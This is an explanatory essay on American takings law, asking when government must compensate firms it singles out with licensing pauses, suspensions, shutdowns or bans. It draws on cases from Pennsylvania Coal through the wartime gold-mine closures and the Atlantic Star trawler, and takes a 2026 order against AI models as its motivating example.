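# Compensation for Government Restrictions That Single Out Particular Firms

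## What does it mean to single out a firm, and when does government normally pay?

Governments sometimes stop one business, or a handful of businesses, from doing something that was lawful the day before. A regulator freezes the licences a firm needs, suspends a product or orders a plant to close. The owners keep their buildings, machines and patents but lose the income from them, while everyone else gets whatever safety the restriction brings. Whether the public should pay for that loss is an old question that arose over mines, mills and brickyards. It now arises over artificial intelligence too, because an order of June 2026 took two models of the AI developer Anthropic offline.

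American law addresses the question in the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." The clause also binds the states, through the Fourteenth Amendment. It allows government to take property but requires it to pay. A *taking* is government's acquisition or destruction of private property rights for which the clause requires payment. *Just compensation* is that payment, normally the fair market value of what government took, which is the amount a willing buyer would pay a willing seller.

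The Supreme Court said in Armstrong v. United States (1960) that the Takings Clause stops government from forcing "some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public as a whole should bear "in all fairness and justice". This is the standard account of the clause's purpose, and judges still quote it, as the Federal Circuit did in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*, a 2024 dispute over evictions. It seems to cover a firm that government closes for everyone's benefit, but it doesn't settle which burdens the public should bear and which the owner should. For example, government doesn't owe a restaurant owner compensation when inspectors close the restaurant for a week because of rats in the kitchen.

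### Taking property and restricting its use

*Eminent domain* is the power to take private property for public use on payment of just compensation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Takings Clause* gives the clear example of a house that government condemns to widen a road or build a courthouse. Vann (2023), in *The Takings Clause of the Constitution*, explained to members of Congress that government essentially admits it owes compensation when it starts these proceedings. The parties then argue about the price and occasionally about whether the use is public.

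Sometimes government takes possession of property without any such proceeding, or lets someone else occupy it, and the owner has to sue. This is called a *physical taking*. An example is a dam that repeatedly floods a farmer's field. Government must pay for a physical taking, however small it is. A law that made landlords accept a cable company's equipment on their buildings was a physical taking, even though the equipment filled only about one and a half cubic feet.

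A *regulatory taking* is a rule or order that leaves the owner in possession but burdens the property so heavily that the law treats it as a taking. The idea dates from Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon (1922). Pennsylvania had barred coal mining that might make the ground sink under people's houses, and the Supreme Court found that the ban left the owners of the underground coal with almost nothing of value. Justice Holmes wrote that government may regulate property up to a point, but a regulation that goes "too far" is a taking. Courts now decide most such claims under the three-factor Penn Central test.

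Most regulation falls far short of that point. It rests on the *police power*, government's general authority to regulate for health, safety and welfare, usually without paying those who lose by it. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Los Angeles stop a man from making bricks at his own clay pit, to protect the neighbours, without compensating him.

Whether government must pay depends heavily on whether an order takes property, for government or for someone else, or only restricts what the owner may do with it. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had given union organisers a right to enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The majority held that this gave the organisers part of what the growers owned, the right to keep people out, and was therefore a physical taking. Orders to stop mining gold and bans on selling eagle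 feathers are restrictions on use. An order to stop selling a product looks much more like these, because the firm still owns everything and nobody else has gained access to its property. So the firm cannot rely on the simple rule for physical takings and has to persuade a court that the restriction went too far.

### Why most losses go unpaid

By default, the law does not require government to compensate owners for the effects of regulation, so an owner who wants payment has to argue for an exception. The reason is partly historical. In *The Original Understanding of the Takings Clause and the Political Process*, Treanor (1995) argued that the Takings Clause originally protected owners against physical seizure but not against regulations that lowered the value of their property. In Treanor's view, the founding generation thought the political process was especially likely to fail to protect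 physical possession. Well into the twentieth century, the Supreme Court took a similar position, holding that health and safety rules were not takings.

The practical reason seems stronger. Almost every law changes the value of somebody's property, and Holmes conceded in the opinion that created regulatory takings that government could hardly go on if it had to pay for every loss in value caused by a change in the general law. Even *Uncompensated Takings*, a law review article that defends payment for seized property, starts from the fact that legal change is everywhere and routinely causes losses that nobody compensates. Firms that gain from a new law also usually keep the gain.

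The size of a loss does not determine whether government must pay for it. A company can lose most of its income to a lawful rule and have no claim, while a landlord is compensated for a cable box. *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (Michelman, 1967) gives other examples. If government takes a foot or two of unused frontage to renovate a highway, it very likely has to pay the owner, but if the same works divert traffic and ruin the owner's business, it may owe nothing. Military jets that fly low over a house give the owner a claim, but respectable authority at the time denied one to a neighbour who suffered the same noise from jets passing just to the side. Michelman traced such results partly to the courts' need for rules that they could state in general terms and apply to everyone alike, but he did not think this made the results fair.

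### Three forms of singling out

*Singling out* means placing a public burden on one or a few identifiable owners, either by name or by a definition that only they meet. The clearest case is a law or order that names the firm, such as an agency's letter telling one manufacturer to stop shipping.

A legislature can restrict a particular firm without naming it. Suppose a statute covers every company that trains an AI model with more than a stated amount of computing power, and only four companies have that much. The text is general, but anyone could list the companies it covers. This looks like ordinary regulation if the threshold tracks the danger and newcomers will cross it next year, but a definition built from features peculiar to one incumbent is close to naming that firm.

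A general rule can also happen to hit one firm hardest. For example, a ban on a solvent may bind every factory in the country when only one factory relies on it entirely. The owner on the emptied highway in Michelman's example is in much the same position. Such a rule singles out the firm only in effect. The firm's complaint is the weakest of the three because government did not choose it, either directly or by description, though its loss may be just as concentrated.

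Singling out a firm does not by itself determine whether government must pay. Government singles out an owner whenever it condemns a particular house to build a road, and this is generally accepted as long as the owner is paid. Health inspectors who close a restaurant because it has rats also single it out, but government owes the restaurant nothing. The eviction ban in the 2024 case covered landlords across the country, yet it may still turn out to be a taking.

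Singling out a firm does give reason for suspicion, because legislators who pass a general rule must answer to everyone it binds, and a burden on one firm lacks that check. In Kelo v. City of New London (2005), the Supreme Court let a city condemn private land under a redevelopment plan, but it raised a related concern, warning that taking an individual property for another private owner outside any such plan would suggest a private purpose. Michelman similarly described the whole task of the courts in these cases as deciding when government may carry out a programme and leave its costs "disproportionately concentrated upon one or a few persons".

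### From a pause to a ban

The restrictions at issue differ in how much activity they stop and for how long. The mildest is a *licensing pause*, during which government stops granting or processing the permissions a business needs, usually delaying new operations while existing ones continue. A *suspension order* requires a firm already doing business to stop offering or developing a product for a limited time. A *mandated shutdown* closes an operation or withdraws a product with no fixed date of return, so the owner cannot tell whether to keep staff and equipment ready. A *permanent ban* rules out any return.

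This ranking compares the restrictions themselves, and the financial losses can follow the opposite order. A licensing pause may put a start-up out of business if its only product is awaiting approval, while a large company may lose little from a month's suspension of one of its many products.

Temporary restrictions on use are also treated differently from temporary physical takings. The Supreme Court treats a physical appropriation as a taking whether it is permanent or temporary, and its length affects only the amount due. A government that occupies a warehouse for a month therefore owes about a month's rent, but it doesn't automatically owe compensation if it only forbids the owner to use the warehouse for that month.

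### Claiming against the United States

A firm that wants money from the federal government normally sues in the United States Court of Federal Claims. Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, and the Tucker Act gives that consent for certain money claims. The Act covers "any claim against the United States founded either upon the Constitution" or upon a federal statute, regulation or contract (U.S. Code, 2011). Appeals go to the Federal Circuit. The Court of Federal Claims can award compensation, but it generally cannot order the government to stop, as Vann noted. A firm that wants the restriction lifted goes to a federal district court and argues, under the Administrative Procedure Act, that the agency broke the law. *Takings Claims in the United States Court of Federal Claims*, an introduction to that court for prospective claimants, discusses how to choose between the two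 routes.

The choice of suit determines what the firm can win. In a takings claim, the firm seeks payment from the government for an order that stays in force. If the firm instead challenges the order's legality and wins, the judge strikes the order down and the firm may reopen, but it usually gets no compensation for the months it was closed.

The eviction litigation illustrates both. In September 2020 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) halted evictions of many tenants who had not paid their rent, and with extensions the halt lasted nearly a year. One group of property owners challenged its legality. In August 2021 the Supreme Court found them "virtually certain to succeed" and let a lower court's ruling against the halt take effect, which ended the policy but compensated no one.

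Another group sued for compensation. The government replied that the CDC had exceeded its powers, and that an unauthorised act could not be a taking. The Federal Circuit rejected this defence two to one. The majority reasoned that an official who breaks the law can still be acting for the government, if the act falls within the normal scope of the official's duties and Congress has not clearly forbidden it. Otherwise officials could occupy a property, fight the owner in court for months, and then refuse to pay because the occupation was unauthorised.

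The dissenting judge thought that an injunction was the only remedy for an unauthorised act, and warned that the government's liability could pass $50 billion. The full court declined to rehear the case in June 2025, by seven votes to three, and the government let its deadline for going to the Supreme Court pass that November, according to *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), written for the National Apartment Association, a landlords' trade body. The judges had held only that the complaint stated a valid claim, and sent the case back, but Poist treated the ruling as a finding that the halt was a taking.

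They also accepted it as a claim of *physical* taking, because non-paying tenants had stayed on the property against the landlords' will and the landlords had expressly given up any regulatory taking argument. A firm ordered to stop selling something could use the reasoning about unlawful acts but would struggle to apply the rest of the reasoning to its own case.

Owners who win still tend to recover less than they lost. Government pays for the property it takes but usually not for the losses that follow, though there are exceptions. When the government took over a laundry during the Second World War, the Supreme Court made it pay for the customers the business lost in the meantime. In June 2026, however, the Court ruled against fuller compensation for a Michigan house that a county had seized over roughly $2,200 in alleged tax debt. The county had appraised the house at $194,400 and sold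 it at auction for about $76,000. The Court held unanimously that the owner's estate was entitled only to what remained of the auction price after the debt. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County*, objected that none of the precedents the Court relied on had addressed whether the owner should get market value. The ruling concerns tax sales, so market value remains the normal measure elsewhere.

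### What the law requires and what would be fair

Whether the law requires payment is a separate question from whether payment would be fair or wise, and either answer can be yes when the other is no. Some economically minded scholars think that government should ideally pay nothing even for land it seizes, because owners could buy private insurance. *Uncompensated Takings* sets out their case and rejects it. Michelman held that the only correct test was whether it is fair to carry out a public measure without paying the person it harms. He doubted that courts could turn that test into satisfactory rules, and he wanted legislatures and agencies to take on more of the work.

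The Takings Clause sets a minimum for compensation, and nothing in the Constitution stops Congress from paying people to whom it owes nothing. During the eviction halt, Congress voted $25 billion in emergency rental assistance in December 2020 and another $21.55 billion less than three months later. The money was ultimately meant for landlords, and it was approved more than three years before the Federal Circuit let their takings claim go forward.

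## How much does singling out count in the takings tests?

A firm that sues over an order aimed at it alone will argue that everyone else is getting safety at the firm's expense. The Supreme Court has taken this complaint seriously since 1922, but as one consideration among several. The firm usually has to show a very large loss as well.

### Reciprocal benefits and public burdens

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922), the coal company had sold the surface of some land in 1878 under a deed that expressly kept its right to mine all the coal underneath. The buyer had accepted the risk and waived any claim for damage. Pennsylvania later banned mining that made houses sink, which gave the surface owners a protection that the buyer had agreed to do without.

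Justice Holmes relied mainly on the size of the company's loss, which the U.S. Supreme Court treated as a matter of degree that depends on the facts of each case. But he also compared the ban on undermining houses with an earlier Pennsylvania law that the Court had upheld. That law could require neighbouring mines to leave a pillar of coal along their shared boundary, to protect the workers in one mine if the other flooded. Each mine owner lost some coal, but the coal left by its neighbour helped protect its own workers. Holmes called this an "average reciprocity of advantage", meaning the people who bear a restriction also get roughly matching benefits from it. The coal company got no comparable benefit from the ban.

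Legal Planet's *Reflections on a Century of Regulatory Takings Law* (2022) recounts that Justice Brandeis dissented and thought the ban was a reasonable use of the police power. In his view, reciprocity did not matter when a rule protected the public from danger, unless one counted the advantage of living and doing business in a civilised community. If Holmes was right, a firm that the government orders to withdraw a dangerous product can ask what it gets in return, whereas on Brandeis's view it already has its return because safety laws protect it too.

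Armstrong v. United States (1960), the source of the principle that some people alone should not bear public burdens, had little to do with comparing owners. A shipbuilder defaulted on a contract for naval vessels, and the federal government took the unfinished hulls. Unpaid suppliers held liens (legal claims on property that secure a debt) on the hulls. Nobody can enforce a lien against the United States, so the liens became worthless, and the Court held that the government owed the suppliers compensation.

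Davidson (2008), in *The Problem of Equality in Takings*, pointed out that the Court in *Armstrong* never asked whether the suppliers were worse off than anyone else in their position. The Court seems to have based its decision on the complete destruction of their liens. *Armstrong* is therefore weaker support for a firm that still owns its product but is forbidden to sell it.

### The three factors of the Penn Central test

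The test for most regulatory takings comes from a dispute over Grand Central Terminal, which New York City designated a landmark in 1967. Its owner, Penn Central, arranged for a developer to build an office tower on top of the station. The developer would pay Penn Central $1 million a year during construction and at least $3 million a year for the next 50 years. The city's landmarks commission refused to allow the tower, which would have been more than 50 storeys tall.

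In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court found no taking by a vote of six to three. The majority admitted that the Court had never found a "set formula" for these cases and named three relevant factors: economic impact, investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action.

On economic impact, the majority noted that a fall in value alone does not establish a taking, citing earlier decisions against owners who had lost about 75% and 87.5% of their property's value. The company had accepted that the terminal could still earn a reasonable return. The company could also transfer its unused building rights to at least eight nearby sites. The majority counted the value of those rights as reducing the loss, though it conceded that they might not have amounted to just compensation if there had been a taking.

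*Investment-backed expectations* are what an owner could reasonably expect to be allowed to do with a property when investing in it. The majority thought that Penn Central's main expectation was to keep running a station with offices and shops, as it had for 65 years, and the landmark law let it do that. In the majority's view, *Mahon* came out differently because the coal company had expressly kept the right that the state then made useless. A firm that must withdraw a product already on sale has a stronger claim than Penn Central had, because it loses an existing use. It may still get no compensation, since the majority also cited the case of a gravel pit that had operated since 1927 and closed under a town's safety ordinance without compensation.

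The character of the government's action is the vaguest factor. The majority said that a physical invasion is more likely to be a taking than a "public program adjusting the benefits and burdens of economic life". An order against one named firm fits that description badly, because it adjusts little except that firm's position. An argument about singling out would fit most naturally under this factor, but the majority addressed it separately, before weighing the effect on the terminal, and rejected it as a reason to find a taking.

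### Four hundred landmarks among a million buildings

Penn Central had argued that landmark laws differ from zoning because they restrict only selected owners. The majority replied that the city had a comprehensive plan covering more than 400 landmarks and 31 historic districts. It contrasted this with "reverse spot" zoning, where a city arbitrarily treats one plot worse than its neighbours. An owner who thought a designation arbitrary could challenge it in court, which Penn Central had not done. The majority also thought the company benefited, like everyone else in New York, from the preservation of the city's other landmarks.

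The Supreme Court's broadest answer was that laws for the general welfare commonly hurt some people more than others. It had already ruled against other owners who were "uniquely burdened": the owner of the Los Angeles brickyard, the owner of the gravel pit, and some people whose red cedars a state ordered cut down because the trees spread a disease to apple orchards.

Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, objected that the city had put the cost of its policy on less than a tenth of one percent of New York's more than one million buildings. Zoning restricts neighbours for one another's benefit, but Rehnquist saw no such reciprocity among a few scattered landmarks. If all New Yorkers had shared the cost of preserving the terminal, each would have paid a few cents a year, but one company bore several million dollars a year. However, Rehnquist accepted that singling out is irrelevant when government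 stops a harmful use of property, so even his dissent offers limited help to the maker of a dangerous product.

An order that names one firm is easier to attack than the landmark law, which also covered 400 other landmarks. With such an order, there may be no published criteria that a court could use to check whether the choice of firm was arbitrary. A statute that covers four companies because they exceed a stated computing threshold falls in between. But these differences bear only on the majority's point about the comprehensive plan, and the brickyard owner, who also bore a restriction alone, received no compensation.

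### Total wipeouts

Owners can avoid the Penn Central test if the loss is complete. South Carolina barred David Lucas from building on two beachfront lots he owned. In Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992), the Supreme Court adopted the *total wipeout rule*: a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking unless property law already barred the use.

Singling out makes no difference under this rule. An owner who has lost everything can win even if thousands of others have too. Justice Stevens, who had joined Rehnquist's dissent in the landmark case, dissented again, arguing that the court should uphold South Carolina's law because it governed the whole coast and did not target particular owners. Justice Scalia's majority opinion rejected that argument.

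Very few owners lose everything, though. Davidson noted Stevens's complaint that an owner who loses 95% might get nothing while one who loses slightly more is paid in full. Scalia conceded that this could happen and answered that takings law is full of all-or-nothing results. Epstein (1996), in *Whose Democratic Vision of the Takings Clause?*, asked why, if voters and legislators can be trusted with regulations that destroy 99% of a property's value, they can't be trusted with the last 1%. The rule also doesn't normally cover temporary freezes, since the Court held in Tahoe-Sierra (2002) that land keeps value for use after the freeze ends.

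The rule may not apply to products at all. In the same opinion, Scalia distinguished land from personal property, meaning movable things such as goods. He reasoned that because states have traditionally controlled commerce closely, the owner of goods should know that a new regulation might make them worthless, at least if their only profitable use is sale or manufacture for sale. A commercial product closely fits that description. The firm's land is real property, but a ban on one product rarely leaves a factory or office site with no other use.

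### The choice of the whole property

A percentage loss depends on what the court measures the loss against. Penn Central said that the city had taken all of its air rights, the right to build in the space above the terminal. The majority considered "the parcel as a whole", meaning the entire city block, rather than treating the air rights as a separate piece of property. On that basis, the company still had a working station. Rehnquist observed that if the air rights were the relevant property, the company had lost its entire return on them.

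Murr v. Wisconsin (2017) is the leading modern decision on this choice. A family owned two adjoining lots beside a river, and local rules stopped them from selling or building on one of the lots separately. Considered alone, that lot had lost most of its value. The Supreme Court looked at how state and local law treated the land, its physical characteristics, and how the restricted part affected the value of the rest. It treated the two lots as one property, whose value had fallen by less than 10%, and found no taking.

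Suppose a firm is worth $10 billion, and the government permanently bans one of its products, which is worth $2 billion, or 20% of the firm. The product belongs to a division worth $4 billion.

| Property the court counts | Value before the ban | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product alone | $2 billion | $2 billion | 100% |
| The division | $4 billion | $2 billion | 50% |
| The whole firm | $10 billion | $2 billion | 20% |

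If the court looks at the product alone, the firm can at least try to argue that its loss is total. If the court looks at the whole firm, the claim very likely fails, even though the government's action and the dollar loss are the same, because the percentage loss is far below the 75% and 87.5% losses for which earlier owners received no compensation. A start-up with only the banned product would lose 100% on any of these measures, so the same ban could be a taking from the start-up but not from its larger competitor.

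The Court designed the considerations in *Murr* for land, so applying them to products involves some guesswork. A product with its own patents, which the firm could sell separately, looks more like a separate property. Shared staff, computers and customers are reasons to treat the whole firm as the property. Customers may also move to the firm's other products. If they bring $500 million of value, the firm's net loss falls to $1.5 billion, or 15%.

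### Retroactive bills and ineffective rules

In Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel (1998), the Supreme Court considered a burden that fell on a few companies but not on any particular piece of property. Eastern had stopped mining coal in 1965. A 1992 statute made it pay for the health care of retired miners who had once worked for it, at an expected cost of $50 million to $100 million.

Four Justices considered this a taking. They objected to severe retroactive liability for a limited group of companies that could not have foreseen it, which is close to an argument about singling out. Justice Kennedy agreed that the statute was unconstitutional as applied to Eastern, but under the Due Process Clause, which limits arbitrary and retroactive laws. He thought the Takings Clause did not apply because the statute demanded money without affecting any identified property. The other four Justices agreed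 with Kennedy about the Takings Clause but would have upheld the statute. Eastern therefore won, although five of the nine Justices rejected the takings argument.

A firm that receives a huge bill for past conduct thus does better to argue due process, and if it wins, it doesn't have to pay the bill. An order to withdraw a product does affect identifiable property, which answers Kennedy's objection. But such an order usually applies only to future sales, so the firm can't usually make the complaint about retroactivity that persuaded Kennedy and the four Justices who found a taking.

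Lingle v. Chevron (2005) removed another argument that firms had used. Hawaii had capped the rent that oil companies could charge dealers who leased their petrol stations. Chevron persuaded the lower courts that the cap was a taking because it would not achieve its purpose, and so failed a test that required regulations to "substantially advance" a legitimate state interest. A unanimous Supreme Court abandoned that test. It reasoned that a regulation's effectiveness does not show how heavy the burden is or how it "is distributed among property owners". An effective regulation can single out an owner just as much as an ineffective one. Fenster (2005), in *The Takings Clause, Version 2005*, called this and two other takings decisions of the same term a "stunning reversal" of the Court's three-decade effort to build constitutional property rights out of the clause.

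After *Lingle*, proving that a shutdown was pointless does not help a firm's takings claim, though it may help show that the order was unlawful. Proving that the firm bears the whole cost might help, because the Court said that how the burden is distributed matters. But the Court gave more weight to severity. It said that all of its remaining tests aim to identify regulations equivalent to seizing the property or ousting the owner, and a modest loss is not equivalent to seizure just because one firm bears it.

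### Singling out in the lower courts

Lower courts have mostly treated singling out as part of the character factor. The Supreme Court had already considered the *Armstrong* principle under that factor in *Bowen v. Gilliard* (1987), when it rejected a claim about welfare payments. In 2007, Minnesota's highest court likewise treated the distribution of burdens as the focus of the factor.

Davidson collected several decisions in which the question of singling out clearly influenced the outcome, often in the government's favor. In 2006, the Court of Federal Claims rejected a landowner's challenge to wetlands enforcement partly because the rules covered every similarly situated owner. In 2005, North Dakota's Supreme Court rejected a claim over a building freeze, relying in part on findings that the freeze had affected other developers too.

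The best example on the other side is a case about subsidised housing. Owners of low-income housing had a contractual right to pay off their mortgages early and leave the federal programme, and Congress restricted that right. In Cienega Gardens v. United States (2005), the Court of Federal Claims found a taking, stressing that Congress had targeted these owners rather than all landlords or all taxpayers. The Federal Circuit set that judgment aside in 2007 because the trial court had not measured the loss against the value of the property as a whole. In another owner's case under the same statutes, the Federal Circuit held in 2011 that a loss of 18%, close to the 20% in the example above, was too small to be a taking.

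Singling out is therefore best understood as part of the character factor rather than as a separate ground for compensation. It can strengthen a claim based on a very large loss, but it is unlikely to win compensation for a firm that has lost only a fifth of its value. Evidence that a rule applies generally seems to help the government more reliably than evidence of targeting helps owners.

### Should takings law compare owners at all?

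Richard Epstein, a law professor who has long argued for stronger property rights, thinks the Court had the right rule in *Armstrong* and abandoned it in *Penn Central*. In *The Curse of 'Penn Central'*, Epstein (2026) proposed that government should pay for whatever it takes, however much the owner has left, so New York should have bought the air rights at their market price. He also objected that nobody knows what distinguishes an investment-backed expectation from ordinary property, and urged the Court to overrule the decision. Under his rule, the firm in the example would be owed $2 billion whether its other products were worth nothing or $8 billion, unless the ban fell within the traditional power to stop nuisances, which Epstein accepts.

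Epstein explains more clearly in an earlier article why it matters who bears a burden. In his example, ten equal landowners want to preserve some wetlands. If each must give up a tenth of their land, all of them will weigh the benefit against the cost, and they need no compensation because they would only be taxing themselves to pay themselves. If all the wetlands are on one owner's land, the other nine can vote for preservation at no cost to themselves.

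Suppose preservation costs that owner $100,000 and is worth $6,000 to each of the ten, or $60,000 in total. Without compensation, nine people each gain $6,000 by voting yes, although the group loses $40,000. If the ten must share the cost of compensation equally, each pays $10,000 for a benefit worth $6,000, so they vote no. They would still vote yes if preservation were worth $200,000 to the group.

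This is a good argument for paying a firm that government has singled out. It is a weaker argument for Epstein's general rule, because compensation does least when everyone shares the burden. The rule would also require officials to estimate the loss from every restriction that did not itself compensate owners in this way, the difficulty Holmes saw in 1922. Epstein has acknowledged part of the problem. Criticising a Senate bill that would have compensated owners only for losses above 30%, he doubted that any assessor could tell a 29% loss from a 31% one. Paying for every loss removes that threshold, but someone still has to estimate each loss.

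Davidson, by contrast, wants to remove all comparisons between owners from takings law. Complaints about unequal burdens would fall under the Equal Protection Clause, which requires government to treat similar people alike. The Takings Clause would then cover only the rare regulation that amounts to expropriation.

Davidson argued in part that claims of singling out are circular. Courts protect some minorities closely because a shared characteristic leaves them politically weak, but owners who complain of a regulation may have nothing in common except the regulation. Almost any law creates such a group, so the group's existence is not evidence that the political process has failed. Davidson also saw no principled way to decide how general a law must be, or when a gap between burdens and benefits becomes unfair. Judges would end up asking whether the legislature had drawn a rational line,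 which equal protection law already covers. A stricter approach would often most benefit the firms with the most property and political influence.

The circularity objection is strongest against claims by owners whom a general rule happens to hit hardest. It is weaker when an order names a firm, because officials themselves identified the firm before anyone brought a claim. The line-drawing objection is harder to answer, because a restriction that covers only four companies may have been written to target them or may cover every company engaged in the dangerous activity.

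The move to equal protection would leave owners much worse off. For ordinary economic regulation, a court upholds a distinction if it can conceive of any rational basis for it. The Supreme Court confirmed in Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000) that a single firm can bring an equal protection claim. The firm may win if officials acted irrationally or out of hostility, but most safety orders have a conceivable justification. If the firm wins, it normally gets the order lifted rather than payment for it.

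Several scholars think this misses the purpose of the Takings Clause. John Echeverria argued that takings law should compensate owners when government acts *legitimately* but places a severe and disproportionate burden on one or a few of them. An order can be rational and still make one firm bear the cost of a benefit to everyone. John Fee went further and would treat a land-use restriction as a taking if it applied to only one owner, but not if it covered a broad community and was reasonably designed for that community's overall benefit.

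Davidson called the point about compensation an important concern but replied that owners had generally used the clause to get regulations struck down rather than to get paid. This reply is not very persuasive for federal orders, because claimants in the Court of Federal Claims are asking for money. The landlords who sued there over the eviction halt kept up their claim for years after it ended, when there was nothing left to strike down.

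## What have courts done when government closed or froze a business?

American courts have rarely made government pay for closing a business or withholding its licence. Owners have won several of these cases at trial, once for $133.5 million, but then lost on appeal. The appeal judges mostly found that the owner had no right to carry on the business, or should not have counted on doing so, so they had little reason to ask whether the government had singled the owner out.

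### Closed gold mines and seized coal mines

The closest precedent for a mandated shutdown comes from the Second World War. By 1942 the United States was short of copper and other metals for defence, and of skilled miners to dig them, but the gold mines still had skilled miners. In October 1942 the War Production Board, which allocated scarce materials during the war, issued order L-208. The order exempted small mines but required other nonessential gold mines to stop breaking new ore within seven days and to stop almost all work except maintenance within 60. The Board revoked it in June 1945.

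Six mine owners sued for the loss of their right to mine gold during that time, and the Court of Claims held that the government owed them compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The government had estimated its potential liability at $30 million to $60 million.

Justice Burton, writing for the majority, stressed that the government had not occupied or used the mines. It had "no need for the gold or the gold mines" and only wanted machinery and workers to go elsewhere. Burton reasoned that the mines would also have had to close if the Board had banned the use of scarce machinery, and he did not think a direct order to close became a taking merely because officials had worded it differently. He added that temporary economic restrictions in wartime were insignificant compared with the uncompensated loss of life and freedom.

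In May 1943 the U.S. government seized most of the country's coal mines to avert a national strike, including a Pewee Coal Company mine that it held until October. It made the managers act as its agents, required every mine to fly the American flag and had placards put up reading "United States Property!" In United States v. Pewee Coal Co. (1951), all nine Justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the seizure of Pewee's mine was a taking.

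Pewee still received only $2,241.26, about 6% of the $36,128.96 its mine lost under government control. The Court of Claims awarded this mainly for a wage increase that a government board had recommended. The company did not appeal, so the Supreme Court could not raise the award, which it upheld by five votes to four. Four Justices thought the government should bear the losses of a business it ran, as any proprietor would. Justice Reed, the fifth vote, would have made the government pay only for losses it had caused. Justice Burton and three others dissented because they saw no loss to compensate.

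These results are hard to defend as fair. Pewee's mine kept working during its five-month seizure, and the company was owed compensation, while the gold mines stood idle for more than two years and their owners got nothing. Justice Harlan, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's gold mine ruling, pointed out that L-208 was the only wartime order that expressly required a lawful and productive industry to shut down. All the government wanted from the mines was for them to stand idle and release their workers, and it got that. Harlan thought it made no sense for payment to depend on whether officials had taken "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag".

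Harlan seems right that the owners were no better off than if the government had seized the mines. But his argument is hard to limit, because the government wants every business it closes to sit idle. The majority's rule is easier to apply, though it makes it cheaper for the government to close a mine than to seize and run it.

Later courts and officials have cited the gold mine ruling in peacetime disputes, although it could be read as a wartime exception. The Supreme Court quoted it in the Grand Central Terminal case in 1978, and the Justice Department relied on it in the 1980s to defend a halt to nuclear reprocessing.

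In the same litigation, the Court of Claims dismissed the claims of three other gold companies because they had not shown that they could have kept operating without L-208. Earlier orders had already stopped gold mines from buying machinery and supplies. A firm may have the same difficulty proving its claim if its product was failing or another rule would have stopped it.

The mine owners also sought compensation from Congress. From 1945 onwards, members introduced bills to compensate them, and a House subcommittee recommended approval, but none became law. In 1952 Congress passed an Act that let the owners sue after the normal deadline. The owners argued that it also entitled them to payment, but the majority held that it only lifted the deadline. Justice Frankfurter, in a separate dissent, found the Act ambiguous and wanted the Court of Claims to interpret it before anyone decided the constitutional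 question. A legislature that wants closed firms to receive compensation should therefore say so explicitly.

### A nuclear plant without a licence

The best precedent for a licensing pause concerns a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. Allied-General Nuclear Services built it to reprocess spent fuel from nuclear power stations by separating the reusable uranium and plutonium from the radioactive waste. The company needed one permit to build the plant and a separate licence to operate it. It got the construction permit in December 1970 and started work in 1971.

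Plutonium can also be used in nuclear weapons, and in 1974 India carried out an atomic test with plutonium from a reprocessing plant. In April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely. That December, as the Barnwell plant neared completion, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ended most of the proceedings on reprocessing licences. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but the company sued for $500 million instead of asking the Commission to reopen its application.

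In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, the U.S. Claims Court ruled against the company because the licensing rules already existed when it invested and it could have foreseen that officials might use them in this way. The court did so even though it accepted, for the purposes of its decision, that the government had "encouraged and exhorted" private firms to enter the business and that the Commission had given up domestic reprocessing as a "bargaining chip" in efforts to reach an international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The owners of one plant bore much of the cost of pursuing an agreement that would benefit the whole country.

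The Federal Circuit agreed in 1988 that there had been no taking. The Justice Department's brief in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988), which successfully opposed a further appeal, quotes two separate grounds for the ruling. One was that nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that endangers the public. The other was that the company built the plant knowing that it could not operate without a licence and that the Commission had to consider national defence before granting one. In 1971, while an environmental review was pending, the Commission had told the company that it could "proceed with construction at their own risk".

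The government's encouragement did not change this. The judges accepted that officials had engaged in "jawboning", or informal persuasion, but found that nobody had promised the company a licence or made a contract with it. In a companion ruling, *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit also ruled against a supplier that had built a costly fleet to carry spent fuel to Barnwell. The fleet became useless when the plant could not open.

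The length of the pause did not help the company either. In 1979, a different federal appeals court had upheld the 1977 halt but warned that the Commission could not leave applications undecided under an open-ended moratorium. An applicant who had waited too long could return to court, so the natural remedy for excessive delay was an order making the Commission decide. The Claims Court also thought the company's claim for money was premature because the Commission had never refused the licence.

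A court may regard a firm's claim as too early until the regulator refuses a licence, and after a refusal the government can argue that the firm always knew this might happen. The Atomic Energy Act requires compensation in one situation, when the Commission itself occupies or operates a private nuclear facility. The Supreme Court drew much the same line between the coal mines and the gold mines.

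### A law that affected one ship

In 1996 a predecessor of American Pelagic Fishing Company bought a large hull, which a Norwegian shipyard converted into a trawler that could freeze its own catch. The company invested nearly $40 million in the ship, the *Atlantic Star*. The project suited official policy at the time. A regional fishery council had concluded in 1996 that American firms lacked the large vessels needed to compete abroad. For 1997 regulators set the allowable catch of Atlantic mackerel at 1.178 million metric tons, and commercial boats landed only 15,406.

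The company had its permits by the summer of 1997, but opponents feared that a ship as large as the 369-foot *Atlantic Star* would harm the fisheries. Members of Congress introduced bills against vessels at least 165 feet long with engines of more than 3,000 horsepower. The bills failed, so Congress put a similar restriction into a spending law, which cancelled the ship's permits and prevented it from getting new ones. The restriction affected no other vessel at the time, which makes it a very clear example of singling out a firm by description.

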